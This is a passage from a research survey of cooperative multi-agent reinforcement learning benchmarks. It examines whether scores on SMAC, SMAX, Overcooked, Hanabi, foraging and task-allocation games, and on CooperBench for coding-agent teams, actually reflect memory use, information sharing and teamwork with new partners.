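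A new enemy can also change what teammates must do for each other. On 2m_vs_1z, two Marines fight one Zealot. In SMAC, the Zealot turns towards whichever Marine is attacking it, so the Marines can take turns shooting to keep it running back and forth. In SMAC-Hard, the Zealot sticks to one target, so one Marine has to lead it away while the other shoots. All five methods won 0% of battles on this map, which had been easy before. The new tactic requires the Marines to divide roles according to which of them the Zealot targets, but it also requires very precise movement from the Marine being chased. The win rates don't show whether the methods failed because of the roles or the movement.

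*SLICR* (Rafieioskouei, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) extended SMAC-Hard by using multi-agent learning algorithms to produce a range of enemy strategies. A learned enemy is less likely than a scripted one to have a fixed weakness, but playing against it still tests how a team responds to opponents.

### How much room is left

Win rates on SMACv2 remain well below 100%. The table gives results from two sets of experiments on the five-against-five Protoss map, one of the benchmark's smallest.

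| Source | QMIX | MAPPO | Best method reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentMixer* (2024) | – | 51 | 68 |
| *MAGIC* (2026) | 36.8 | 47.5 | 66.5 |

The best result in 2026 is no higher than the one from 2024, but the two papers used different settings, so their figures aren't strictly comparable. The method in *MAGIC* won 83% to 98% of battles on five of the original SMAC maps. In *AgentMixer*, MAPPO won only 29% to 40% of battles with ten units on each side. As late as November 2026, *MASTARS* reported that the QMIX teams it used to collect SMACv2 data fell short of near-expert win rates, which it defines as close to 100%.

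On a symmetric map, both sides have the same unit types, so from a mirrored start a team that fought only as well as the enemy does under its fixed order should win about half the time. MAPPO's 47.5% is roughly at that level. How much higher a team could score is unknown, because some random starts may be unwinnable, especially when enemies surround the team. A hand-written program that won far more often than the learners, as programs did on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, would show that higher scores are possible. It would also show what kind of skill the learners lack. If the program's units used only their own observations, teamwork would explain little of the gap.

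## Do high-scoring agents use memory and information about their teammates?

A low win rate on SMACv2 could mean that units lack information from teammates, that they can't remember what they saw, or that they fight badly. In a 2026 audit, Tessera and colleagues looked for more direct evidence by measuring what trained agents' actions depend on. They trained feed-forward and recurrent versions of IPPO and MAPPO on 37 scenarios, with ten training runs for each version of each algorithm. A feed-forward agent chooses its action from its current observation alone, while a recurrent agent also carries forward a summary of earlier steps, which gives it a memory. Each agent had its own network, unlike in most of the SMAC studies, where agents shared one.

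The audit covered StarCraft-like battles in SMAX, the fast simulator modelled on SMAC, but not Level-Based Foraging.

### The measures

The simplest measure is the score gap between agents with and without memory:

$$\Delta_{\text{Mem}} = J(\pi_{\text{RNN}}) - J(\pi_{\text{FF}}),$$

where $J$ is the average return in tests, RNN stands for the recurrent agents and FF for the feed-forward ones. Tessera and colleagues paired runs that used the same algorithm and random seed. They counted memory as helpful if a statistical test found a gain that would appear less than 5% of the time if memory made no difference.

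A score gap doesn't reveal what agents do with their memory, or whether they respond to teammates. For that, the researchers used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X).$$

$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$, and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $X$ is known. Suppose a Marine shoots half the time and retreats half the time, so there is one bit of uncertainty about its choice. If its teammate's position lets an onlooker predict the choice correctly 75% of the time, 0.81 bits remain. The mutual information is the difference, 0.19 bits, or 19% of the original uncertainty. Conditional mutual information, $I(X;Y \mid Z)$, is the information $X$ gives about $Y$ to an onlooker who already knows $Z$.

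In the table, $O$ is an agent's current observation, $A$ is its action, $H$ is its memory, $\tau$ is all its observations and actions up to the previous step, and $h$ is $\tau$ plus the current observation.

| Measure | Formula | What a positive value means |
|---|---|---|
| History-action relevance | $I(H_t^i; A_t^i \mid O_t^i)$ | An agent's past helps predict its action, beyond what it sees now |
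| Private information flow | $I(h_t^i; A_t^j \mid h_t^j)$ | What agent $i$ has seen helps predict agent $j$'s action, beyond everything $j$ has seen |
| Same-moment coupling | $I(A_t^i; A_t^j \mid O_t^i, O_t^j)$ | Two agents' actions go together in a way that their current views don't explain |
| Influence over time | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} I(\tau_{t-1}^i; A_t^j \mid \tau_{t-1}^j)$ | Agent $i$'s past helps predict $j$'s next action, beyond $j$'s own past |

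Tessera and colleagues divided each value by the uncertainty that remained about the action, to put it on a scale from 0 to 1. Most values were small. On SMAX, private information flow was typically between 0.01 and 0.08. For an even choice between two actions, a value of 0.08 would mean that an onlooker could predict the action correctly about two times in three.

Estimates from limited data tend to be above zero even when there is no relationship, so the researchers set a threshold by shuffling each agent's actions within each episode. Shuffling preserves how often the agent takes each action but breaks the link between its actions and everything else. A measure passed if its value on the real data exceeded its average on the shuffled data. The researchers took the highest value over all agents and then over all versions of the algorithms, so a scenario passed if any agent in any version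 showed the property.

### Values that should be zero

Some of these measures have exact values that follow from how the agents work. A feed-forward agent chooses its action using only its current observation and its own random draw. Once that observation is known, the agent's history doesn't help predict its action, so its history-action relevance is exactly zero. But in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make soup together, the audit's estimates for feed-forward IPPO ranged from 0.10 to 0.17. In four of the game's five original kitchens, they were higher than the estimates for recurrent IPPO, the only version with memory.

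Private information flow should be zero for every team in the audit, recurrent or not. IPPO and MAPPO agents act only on their own observations and memory, so a teammate's history can't improve a prediction of an agent's actions that already uses both. For example, a Marine can't react directly to Zealots that only its teammate has seen. It can react to seeing the teammate retreat, but that retreat is then part of its own history.

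The positive estimates probably come from the estimation method, which compares moments when an agent's history was similar but not identical. The teammate's view of the same battle can explain some of the remaining differences. Shuffling doesn't correct for this, because it breaks the link between an agent's action and its own history, and that link produces the error. A positive private information flow is therefore evidence that a teammate's view is correlated with an agent's actions, but not that the agent needed the teammate's information.

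Same-moment coupling should also be zero for feed-forward agents, since each makes its own random draw. Recurrent agents can have a positive value, for instance if two Marines both count steps and switch targets at step 12. All five original Overcooked kitchens passed the test for coupling, but to two decimal places, recurrent teams did not have a higher estimate than feed-forward teams in any of them.

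A low coupling value doesn't rule out teamwork either. Two feed-forward foragers that see the whole grid could load the same food at the same step in every episode and still have zero coupling, because each agent's action depends only on its own view.

Influence over time can be positive for both kinds of agents because it doesn't account for the agent's latest observation. If one Marine kills a Zealot, its teammate sees one fewer enemy at the next step and may pick another target, even if it isn't watching its partner. Tessera and colleagues treat a pass on this measure as a sign of causal influence, but they also note that their measures capture statistical dependence, not causes.

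### Results across the benchmarks

The table shows how many scenarios passed each test.

| Benchmark | Scenarios | Memory raised scores | Private information flow | Same-moment coupling | Influence over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle environments (MPE) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX, original SMAC maps | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| SMAX, SMACv2-style maps | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MaBrax (robot movement) | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
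| Hanabi, two players | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked, original | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Overcooked V2 | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| **Total** | **37** | **16** | **26** | **24** | **30** |

Memory raised scores significantly in 16 of 37 scenarios (43%). Tessera and colleagues conclude that agents without memory match agents with memory in over half the scenarios, but the lack of a significant gain doesn't prove that the two are equal. In the other 21 scenarios, the median difference favoured the recurrent agents, which have memory, in five and the feed-forward agents, which don't, in 14. It was zero in two. On one original Overcooked kitchen, the recurrent agents scored 220 points less than the feed-forward agents.

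A recurrent agent can ignore its memory, so the best recurrent policy can't be worse than the best feed-forward one. Where recurrent agents did worse, training must have failed to find a better policy that they could have used. Those results show that memory didn't help these algorithms, but they don't show that memory is useless for the tasks.

In Hanabi, memory added a median of 0.28 points out of 25, which was not significant. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025), in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, had also found almost no difference there with IPPO. They noted that their agents could see the entire discard pile, which reduces the need for memory.

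The two studies' estimates for Hanabi are hard to reconcile. The 2025 estimate of the mutual information between agents' observations and actions was 69% of the maximum possible uncertainty about the actions. The 2026 estimate was 10% to 14% of the actual uncertainty. Actual uncertainty can't exceed the maximum, so dividing by it should have raised the percentage. Either the agents behaved very differently in the two studies, or the estimates depend heavily on how the researchers computed them.

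In MaBrax, each agent controls some of the joints of a simulated robot that has to move forward. Memory helped on only one of the five robots. The 2025 study suggests that a joint's best movement depends mainly on the robot's current position and speed. In the same study, some teams trained without any observations, not even the time step, still earned substantial returns. Yet all five robots passed the tests for private information flow and influence over time. When joints move in a common rhythm, one joint's movement can predict another's even if no agent pays attention to the others.

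Tessera and colleagues regard Overcooked as a check on private information flow. Overcooked V2 hides information from the cooks that the original shows them, and the share of kitchens passing rose from one in five to nine in 11. This suggests that the measure responds somewhat to hidden information. But they trained only IPPO on the original game, so each original kitchen had two chances to pass, one for each version of IPPO, while each V2 kitchen had four. If every estimate had an even chance of exceeding its threshold, 75% of kitchens would pass with two chances and 94% with four. Some of the increase could therefore come from the extra chances.

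The particle environments are the only group in which every scenario passed every test. Within this group, the same algorithm behaved differently when the available information changed. In Speaker-Listener, the listener learns its goal only through a narrow message channel, and influence over time was highest there, at more than 0.15. In Simple Reference, each of two agents can see the other's goal and send messages through a wider channel, and history-action relevance was lowest there, at about 0.06. These differences fit the design of the tasks, and a positive value makes the most sense for influence over time.

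### Why memory helps on SMAX

SMAX differs from SMAC in several ways that could affect the results. It is part of the *JaxMARL* library (2023) and models units as discs on a flat surface instead of running StarCraft II. Each unit type has its real StarCraft sight and attack ranges, as in SMACv2, and SMAX leaves out Medivacs, Colossi and Banelings. Its scripted enemies search for opponents instead of marching to a fixed point. A team earns at most 2 per battle, half for damage and half for winning.

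The table shows the median gain from memory on each map, and the median lead of MAPPO over IPPO.

| Map | Starting positions | Gain from memory | MAPPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | fixed | 1.24 | 0.01 |
| 3s5z | fixed | 1.17 | 0.28 |
| 8m | fixed | 1.13 | 0.10 |
| 10m_vs_11m | fixed | 0.95 | −0.15 |
| 5m_vs_6m | fixed | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | fixed | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| 3s_vs_5z | fixed | 0.23 | 0.14 |
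| 3m | fixed | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| 6h_vs_8z | fixed | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| 5 random units | random | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| 10 random units | random | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 20 random units | random | 0.21 | 0.15 |

Memory helped significantly on all 12 maps. The maximum score is 2, so a gain of 1.24 on 2s3z means that the feed-forward team in a typical pair scored at most 0.76 and won no more than 38% of its battles. In SMAC, open-loop MAPPO did as well on that map as MAPPO with full observations.

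These results are compatible. Ellis and colleagues tested whether a team could win without observing the battle, while the audit measured which information agents with ordinary observations learned to use. A team can benefit from information that another good policy doesn't need. The simulators also differ, and Tessera and colleagues didn't train open-loop teams on SMAX.

Ellis and colleagues gave their open-loop agents the time step. *JaxMARL* doesn't list it among the things SMAX agents observe, so a feed-forward agent may have no way to tell how far a battle has progressed. A recurrent agent can count steps, so on maps with fixed starting positions, memory could raise scores by letting agents memorise a sequence of actions. It could also help them keep track of enemies that move out of sight. Giving feed-forward agents the time step would show how much of the gain from memory comes from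 counting steps.

Memorised sequences can't explain the gains on the three random maps, because the units and their positions change from battle to battle. Agents there probably use memory to keep track of the battle. These gains are smaller than the largest ones on fixed maps, but memory may matter just as much, because the gap can't be large when neither version of a team wins often. This may also be why the gain on 6h_vs_8z is so small.

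A strong link between observations and actions doesn't rule out memorised play. On 5m_vs_6m, the current observation accounted for about 59% of the uncertainty about a recurrent IPPO agent's actions, compared with 33% on the random five-unit map. But this percentage could be near 100% even for an agent that replayed a fixed sequence of actions. If every battle unfolds the same way, the observation at each step identifies the step, which determines the action.

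### Information from teammates on SMAX

Six of the nine original maps and two of the three SMACv2-style maps passed the test for private information flow, 67% in each case. Tessera and colleagues conclude that information already flowed between agents on several original maps, and that the redesign may not have increased it as intended. With only three redesigned maps, one more pass would have raised their share to 100%, so the comparison could easily miss a real increase. The exact value of this measure is zero for agents that act separately, so the passes don't show that units on either set of maps needed information from their teammates.

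The comparison is also a weak test of SMACv2 as it was intended. SMAX copies SMACv2's random units and starting positions, but its description doesn't include the extended partial observability challenge, the part of SMACv2 meant to make units depend on what their teammates see.

Four of the nine original maps passed the test for same-moment coupling, but none of the SMACv2-style maps did. Tessera and colleagues suggest that units on the random maps coordinate by positioning themselves one after another instead of acting at the same time. Alternatively, recurrent agents on the fixed maps may have learned to count steps and change tactics together, which random starts prevent. Little data supports either explanation, because the estimated coupling on SMAX is 0.03 or less in most cases.

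MAPPO scored higher than IPPO on 11 of the 12 maps, with its largest leads on the maps with five and ten random units. In *JaxMARL*'s own experiments, MAPPO also significantly outperformed IPPO on SMAX, even though similar agents shared a network. On SMACv2, the two methods performed almost identically. Independent and centralised training may therefore perform equally well on a StarCraft benchmark but not on a simulator modelled on it.

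### Memory improvability

The closest concept to the audit in single-agent research is memory improvability. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) calls a task memory-improvable if agents with more information about its state score higher than agents with less, all else being roughly equal. Its test suite, POBAX, contains only memory-improvable tasks.

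In the game Battleship, for example, an agent might see only whether its last shot hit, or a grid of all its hits and misses, or the positions of the ships themselves. An agent that sees only the last result but has a good memory should be able to do as well as one that sees the grid. Comparing the scores of agents with different views therefore shows how much a perfect memory would help, even if no algorithm has learned to use one.

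The audit compared agents with the same view and different networks, and Tao and colleagues show why this can mislead. In some simulated robot tasks, they hid the robot's joint speeds from a recurrent agent and showed a feed-forward agent everything. The recurrent agent often scored higher anyway. Recovering the hidden speeds couldn't explain its advantage, because the feed-forward agent already had them, so the recurrent network must have helped in some other way, such as by making training easier.

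Tessera and colleagues tried to exclude such cases by also requiring history-action relevance to exceed its threshold. But all 37 scenarios met this requirement, so it never changed a result.

Tao and colleagues also found that the number of copies of a task that an agent trains on in parallel can change its score drastically. The audit's default settings for the particle environments gave feed-forward MAPPO 128 copies and recurrent MAPPO 16. Over the same total number of steps, the recurrent agents therefore collected eight times as many batches of experience and updated their networks more often. This difference may explain some of the gain from memory in those environments. The SMAX result is more reliable because the default settings for its versions differed only in the recurrent layer.

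Tao and colleagues did not cover multi-agent tasks, but their approach would suit teams well. Researchers could train some agents on their own observations alone and others with their teammates' observations added, then compare the scores. This would avoid the problem with private information flow, because the agents could act on the added observations. One experiment of this kind on SMACv2 found that MAPPO agents that saw the full state did about as well as ordinary ones.

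Existing results for Level-Based Foraging allow a rough comparison of agents with full and limited sight. In Papoudakis and colleagues' experiments, limiting sight to two squares lowered IPPO's score by more than 0.2 on both grids tested under the two conditions. IQL kept its perfect score on the smaller grid, so whether limited sight lowers the score depends on the algorithm. The drop in IPPO's score also combines the effects of hidden food and hidden teammates. Agents can remember where food is because it stays in place, but teammates keep moving. A third version that hid distant food but always showed the teammate's position would separate the two effects.

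## Do equal scores mean equal teamwork, and does it survive a new partner?

Mutual information can show that agents' actions are related, but not whether the agents helped each other or got in each other's way. Researchers can measure this more directly by counting specific events, such as how often two agents pick the same job or how often one tries to lift food that is too heavy for it. They can also replace a teammate with one the agents have never played with and see how much of the score remains.

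### Equal returns in a task-allocation game

Cardei and colleagues built STAT, a task-allocation game, to make coordination failures easy to see. Agents share a set of jobs spread over a map. Free agents choose jobs at the same time, then travel to them and carry them out. If several choose the same job, the closest agent keeps it and the others lose a turn. Agents can't choose to idle while jobs remain, so these lost turns come only from clashes.

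The researchers compared up to nine methods on each of nine configurations, which gave 276 pairs. In 121 pairs, the average returns were within 1% of each other. In 38 of these, one method's agents lost turns at least twice as often as the other's. In nine, the gap in lost turns or clashes was at least fivefold.

Some of these gaps could be chance. On the smallest map, MAPPO lost 0.054 turns per round of choices, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.047, so a twofold ratio between two such figures is weak evidence of a real difference. The evidence is firmer on a large map with five agents and 25 jobs, where IQL earned a return of 854 and FDQN, a central controller, earned 858. IQL's agents lost 0.33 turns per round of choices and FDQN's lost 0.10, with confidence intervals of ±0.03 or less.

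This difference doesn't show up in the return because clashes waste little time on such a map. A clash delays an agent by one step, while the team needs roughly 144 steps to finish the 25 jobs and spends most of those steps travelling. The result also doesn't show that independent learning is weak in general, since IPPO's agents lost only 0.11 turns per round.

Agents might clash simply because the reward doesn't tell them not to. To test this, Cardei and colleagues retrained three methods on a map with five agents and 12 jobs, and subtracted a point for every agent that lost a turn:

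$$r_{\text{train}} = r_{\text{task}} - \lambda N_{\text{loss}}, \qquad \lambda = 1.$$

They then measured the return without the penalty, so that the scores stayed comparable.

| Method | Fall in clash rate | Clash rate that remained |
|---|---|---|
| FDQN | 22.4% | 0.076 |
| QMIX | 11.7% | 0.124 |
| IQL | 3.8% | 0.233 |

The return changed by less than 0.4% for all three methods. The missing penalty therefore explains some of the clashes, but IQL's agents still clashed three times as often as the central controller's.

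### Failed loads in foraging

In Cardei and colleagues' experiments, MAPPO and IQL both scored almost perfectly on the 8-by-8 foraging map where two agents must load all food together.

| Measure | MAPPO | IQL |
|---|---|---|
| Return | 0.984 | 0.994 |
| Share of loading attempts that failed | 0.532 | 0.188 |
| Share that failed with enough agents beside the food | 0.034 | 0.004 |
| Food collected per step | 0.167 | 0.194 |

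IQL's failure rate was 65% lower than MAPPO's, but a failed load isn't always a sign of poor teamwork. About 94% of MAPPO's failures happened when the agents beside the food weren't strong enough to load it, which on this map means that the partner hadn't arrived. Failed attempts carry no penalty, so an agent that stood still until its partner came would lower the failure rate without helping the team. IQL's teams also collected 16% more food per step, which is better evidence of a real difference. The return doesn't reflect this speed because it depends only on the food collected.

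A low failure rate can also come from inactivity. On the 10-by-10 map with three agents and full sight, QMIX had the lowest failure rate of the four methods, at 0.206, but a return of only 0.033. MAPPO's robots rarely blocked each other in the warehouse where they delivered almost nothing. Cardei and colleagues advise reading such measures alongside the return. They also acknowledge that all three of their test environments are spatial and that researchers have to use judgement in choosing what to count. Most of their comparisons, they add, can't show that a clash or a failed load causes a lower score.

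*On Diagnostics for Understanding Agent Training Behaviour in Cooperative MARL* (Khlifi, Singh and colleagues, 2023) had already looked beyond returns on LBF. It tracked how random each agent's choices were, how much each update changed its policy, and how often it used each action. On 15x15-3p-5f, MAPPO's policy seemed stuck in a poor strategy for over a million steps, while MAA2C's kept changing and ended up better. That comparison used a single training run. The measures describe each agent separately, so they can help explain a score but can't show whether the agents worked together.

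### The Prediction Game

Agents that train together can also score well by settling on a convention. Tessera and colleagues showed this in a 2025 study using a small test called the Prediction Game. At every step, each of four agents chooses an action and guesses the other three agents' actions. An agent sees only its two neighbours' previous actions. The reward depends on how many guesses are right, so the game seems to require agents to model one another.

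An easier solution is for each agent to always play the same action. Its teammates can learn that action during training and don't need to observe the agent after that. Each of the four agents has four actions, so there are 4⁴ = 256 such fixed arrangements, all equally good.

Tessera and colleagues trained IPPO teams with and without memory, using a separate network for each agent. They also trained "blind" versions, which received no observations, not even the time step. After training, they replaced two of the four agents with partners that repeated a fixed cycle of actions, for example action 1 three times, then action 2 three times, and so on, from a starting point that varied between episodes.

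| Agents | Score with original team | Score with two new partners |
|---|---|---|
| With memory | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Without memory | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| With memory, blind | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Without memory, blind | 9.23 | 4.62 |

The blind teams came within about one point of the best sighted team, so most of the score was available without observing anyone. With new partners, all four versions lost about half their score, and the sighted agents did no better than the blind ones. Agents that know nothing about the newcomers should lose roughly this much. An agent that still predicts its remaining teammate correctly and guesses at random for the two new ones will be right (1 + ¼ + ¼) / 3 = half the time.

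When Tessera and colleagues trained new teams from scratch with two of the cycling partners, the agents with memory learned to identify where each partner was in its cycle and predict what came next. Agents without memory did worse, and blind agents failed. The agents' actions also had higher mutual information with their observations and with their memory. Tessera and colleagues conclude that a benchmark is at fault if it lets agents succeed through conventions. The comparison supports this well for the Prediction Game, because the same learning method behaved differently once conventions no longer worked. However, they tested only IPPO with separate networks, and the new partners never adapted to the agents.

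In the same study, blind agents earned non-trivial returns on MaBrax robots with even less information than the open-loop teams on SMAC, which knew the time step. Agents that observe nothing can therefore earn part of the reward on those robots, though agents that can see may still earn more.

### How a new partner can expose a convention

The standard way to test for conventions is to train the same method several times from different random starting points and pair agents from different runs. Researchers call agents' score with their training partners the self-play score, and their score with partners from other runs the cross-play score. The broader aim, zero-shot coordination, is for agents to work with partners they have not trained with.

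Agents that score perfectly with their own partners can score much lower with new ones. On the foraging task 8x8-2p-2f-c, for example, one pair might learn to collect the westernmost food first and another the northernmost. Both pairs score 1. If we then pair one agent from each, the westernmost piece is also the northernmost in about half of all episodes, and the agents collect everything. In the other half, each agent waits beside a different piece until time runs out, so the cross-play score is about 0.5.

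A drop in cross-play can come from gaps in what agents saw during training, rather than from incompatible conventions. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button controls an odd-numbered and an even-numbered bulb, and the pet determines which of the two lights up. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the pet. He could always be right by checking whether the number is odd or even, so he and Alice don't need to agree on a button. Yet agents trained together failed with other partners, because each Bob had learned about only the bulbs that his own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random did perfectly with everyone.

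Gessler and colleagues found the same weakness in the original Overcooked, which researchers had widely used to test coordination with strangers. They trained ten agents in each of five kitchens, pairing each agent with a copy of itself. They then trained ten more, again only with copies of themselves, but started their episodes from situations recorded when agents from different runs played together.

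| Kitchen | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play after training from varied situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

In two kitchens, the agents lost almost no score with new partners. In the other three, starting them in varied situations recovered most of the lost score, so they had mainly been failing in situations they hadn't met before. The method may work somewhat less well with real strangers, because the recorded situations came from the same group of agents that the researchers later paired up.

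### OvercookedV2 and programs that work with strangers

OvercookedV2 gives one cook information that the other needs. Only cooks near a sign can see which recipe to make, and delivering the wrong dish loses points. Agents trained together often invent a code, such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter to indicate the recipe. In some kitchens, a cook can instead press a button that shows both cooks the recipe, for a small penalty. In others, the cooks have to work out a code during the game from feedback on whether a delivery was right.

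Gessler and colleagues tested ordinary self-play and three alternatives. The first trains agents from varied situations. The second, Other-Play, shuffles the ingredients during training so that agents can't base a code on a particular one. The third, Fictitious Co-Play, trains an agent with a group of other agents at various stages of their training. The table also includes later results from *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026). All figures are averages over the same six kitchens.

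| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 171 | −17 |
| Varied situations | 164 | 12 |
| Other-Play | 142 | 15 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 58 | 16 |
| Programs written by GPT-6 Astra | 179 | 170 |
| Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 | 185 | 176 |

Training in varied situations nearly closed the gap in most of the original kitchens, but it barely helps in OvercookedV2, so that benchmark tests more than familiarity with unusual situations. Gessler and colleagues concluded that agents would need new training algorithms to solve it. In November 2026, Chirra and colleagues showed that coding agents, like the one that wrote programs for SMAC, could solve it without a new training algorithm.

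Each coding agent had up to two hours to write a program for the cooks and test it by playing it with itself. The agent had no access to the simulator's source code or to programs from other runs. The researchers asked for programs that would work with independently written partners. The finished programs ran without the language model and had the highest cross-play scores in all six kitchens.

Programs from the same model might agree because they draw on the same training data. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge this, but found that programs from different models worked well together. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six kitchens when asked, which makes it less likely that it had memorised solutions.

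They also asked the models to aim only for the highest self-play score. The more capable models wrote programs with higher self-play scores and a wider gap between self-play and cross-play. A program can therefore score better with a familiar partner but play worse with an unfamiliar one, even when the same model writes both programs.

Hanabi shows that cross-play can miss incompatible conventions too. In Chirra and colleagues' tests, IPPO scored 24.53 out of 25 with its own partner and 15.63 with a partner from another run. A version of IPPO trained to keep its choices more random scored 24.43 with partners from its other runs, so its runs had converged on compatible conventions. But that version scored 4.41 with a bot that follows conventions human players use, and ordinary IPPO scored 3.96. A program that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote from a plain-language description of those conventions scored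 20.25 with the bot, close to the 21.05 that the bot scores with itself.

Researchers have also tested agents with new teammates on LBF and SMAC. In *Learning to Coordinate with Anyone*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2023) repeatedly generated teammates that played well with suitable partners but badly with the agents in training, then taught the agents to work with them. Across eight scenarios, including some on LBF and two customised SMAC maps, their method performed nearly 20% better on average than the alternatives. Training can prepare agents for a wider range of teammates, but because the SMAC maps were customised, these results don't show how teams trained on the standard maps would do with new teammates.

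### Counting how often teammates help each other

A team can also do well with a new partner without cooperating much. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) measured cooperation in the original Overcooked by counting useful handovers. In a handover, one cook's action makes a later action by the other possible, for example by putting an onion on a counter for the other to pick up. A handover is useful if the object ends up in a finished soup and the cooks don't just pass it back and forth.

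They compared two kitchens. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can make a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, either cook can, although passing onions over the counter is faster. They tested four methods designed for working with unfamiliar partners. The table shows how each method performed when paired with a copy of itself.

| Method | Score, cooperation optional | Useful handovers | Score, cooperation required | Useful handovers |
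|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 120 | 10.23 | 200 | 30.43 |
| MEP | 100 | 1.05 | 140 | 29.50 |
| HSP | 120 | 1.82 | 100 | 22.87 |
| FCP | 60 | 0 | 80 | 16.00 |

COLE and HSP both scored 120 in the kitchen where cooperation was optional, but COLE's cooks made more than five times as many useful handovers. The researchers then paired the agents with people, five in a pilot and 31 in the main study. The correlation between score and useful handovers was 0.81 where cooperation was required and 0.19 where it was optional.

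The correlation is high in the required kitchen partly because every soup there needs several handovers. The best human teams scored 100 with 20 handovers, or 120 with 24 or 25. The low correlation in the optional kitchen is more informative, because a team there could score well whether or not its members helped each other. The same caution applies to the foraging maps without the "c" flag.

In the optional kitchen, the agents failed to follow up 70% to 98% of the time when people did something that could start a handover, compared with 37% to 41% in the required kitchen. Not all of these were ignored invitations, because any onion left on a counter counts as a possible start. But with a scripted partner that always passed onions, COLE's agents still failed to follow up on 89% of its attempts, and HSP's and FCP's followed up on none and scored zero.

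Handovers are only one kind of teamwork, and two cooks who divide the kitchen and stay out of each other's way may be coordinating well without any. Biswas and colleagues also rewarded useful handovers directly during training. The number of handovers rose steadily, but the task score stayed about the same. Similarly, penalising clashes in STAT changed the agents' behaviour but left their return almost unchanged.

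### Does a fixed team need to work with strangers?

Many teams will never have to work with an unfamiliar partner. If a company trains ten warehouse robots together and always deploys them together, it doesn't matter whether one of them could work with another company's robot. In the usual tests on LBF and SMAC, researchers likewise train a team and then measure how that same team performs. Tessera and colleagues' 2025 study also focused mainly on teams that train and play together.

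Conventions are often the best solution for such a team. Human Hanabi players agree before a game on what their hints mean, and nobody considers this cheating. Avoiding conventions can also lower a team's score. In OvercookedV2, Other-Play scored 142 with its own partner, compared with 171 for ordinary self-play. This loss may be shrinking, however. Chirra and colleagues trained a Hanabi network partly by self-play and partly by imitating a program that followed the human conventions. It scored 24.31 with itself, only 0.2 points below ordinary IPPO, and 21.69 with the bot.

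A drop in score with new partners still matters to a fixed team if unfamiliar situations cause it. A robot that fails when a new partner puts a plate on a different counter may fail for the same reason when its usual partner is delayed or breaks down. A company may also need to replace one robot, or update its software, without retraining the whole team. For a permanent team, the most relevant test is often a smaller change than a new partner, such as a familiar teammate that acts a few steps late.

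How much the drop matters also depends on what the score is supposed to show. The original Prediction Game teams did predict one another almost perfectly, but the drop after replacing two members means their scores aren't evidence that they could work out what a partner was doing by watching it. Similarly, a SMAC win rate shows that a team can beat the enemy it faced, but only a test with a different teammate can show whether its members adapt to one another.

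## Do benchmarks for teams of language-model agents measure cooperation?

Researchers also test teams of ready-made language models. The agents exchange messages in plain language, use tools such as a code editor, and usually do no training on the task. The lack of training removes some of the difficulties of LBF and SMAC. Agents don't have to adapt to teammates that change as they learn, and a team can't spend millions of episodes settling on a convention, although copies of one model may share habits from the start. The score depends heavily on how the researchers divide the task, how they let the agents communicate, and how much computation they allow.

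Researchers can test whether dividing the task matters by giving the whole task to one agent, which has the same role as the central controller in the earlier experiments.

| One agent with everything | Team | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| succeeds | fails | The model can do the task, and dividing it caused the failure |
| succeeds | succeeds | The team exchanged what it needed, if no member could succeed with its own part |
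| fails | fails | The task may be too hard for the model |
| fails | succeeds | The team used more computation, or dividing the work made it easier |

Comparing a team with a single agent tests different things depending on whether the team divides the work or the information. If the agents divide only the work, one agent could do all of it, so the comparison tests whether the team's results justify its extra cost. If they divide the information, they must exchange it to succeed, and the single agent, which has all of it, shows how well the model does when no exchange is needed.

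### Splitting the work

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests pairs of coding agents on 652 tasks. Each task has an open-source code repository and two new features that are compatible but usually change the same code. Each agent sees only one feature's description and works on its own copy of the repository, and the two can message each other at any time. The researchers then merge both sets of changes and run the tests for both features. In the solo condition, one agent builds both features.

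Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the solo rate. A smaller action limit can't explain the gap, because each agent could take up to 100 actions, giving a pair twice the solo agent's allowance.

When Khatua and colleagues turned off messages between agents, no model's success rate changed significantly, although some pairs had spent as much as 20% of their steps communicating. Messages did reduce merge conflicts, because the agents could agree on who would edit which lines. But two changes can merge cleanly and still fail the tests, for example if the agents never discussed which parameter values to use. In 50 failures that the researchers reviewed by hand, the most common cause, at 42%, was that an agent had been told its partner's plan but carried on as if the partner wouldn't follow it.

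On 46 of the tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is expected if each extra agent adds a feature that must pass its tests. If every feature passed independently at about 83%, the rate implied by the two-agent result, success would fall to 57% with three agents and 47% with four. The actual drop was steeper, which suggests that larger teams also had more trouble fitting their work together.

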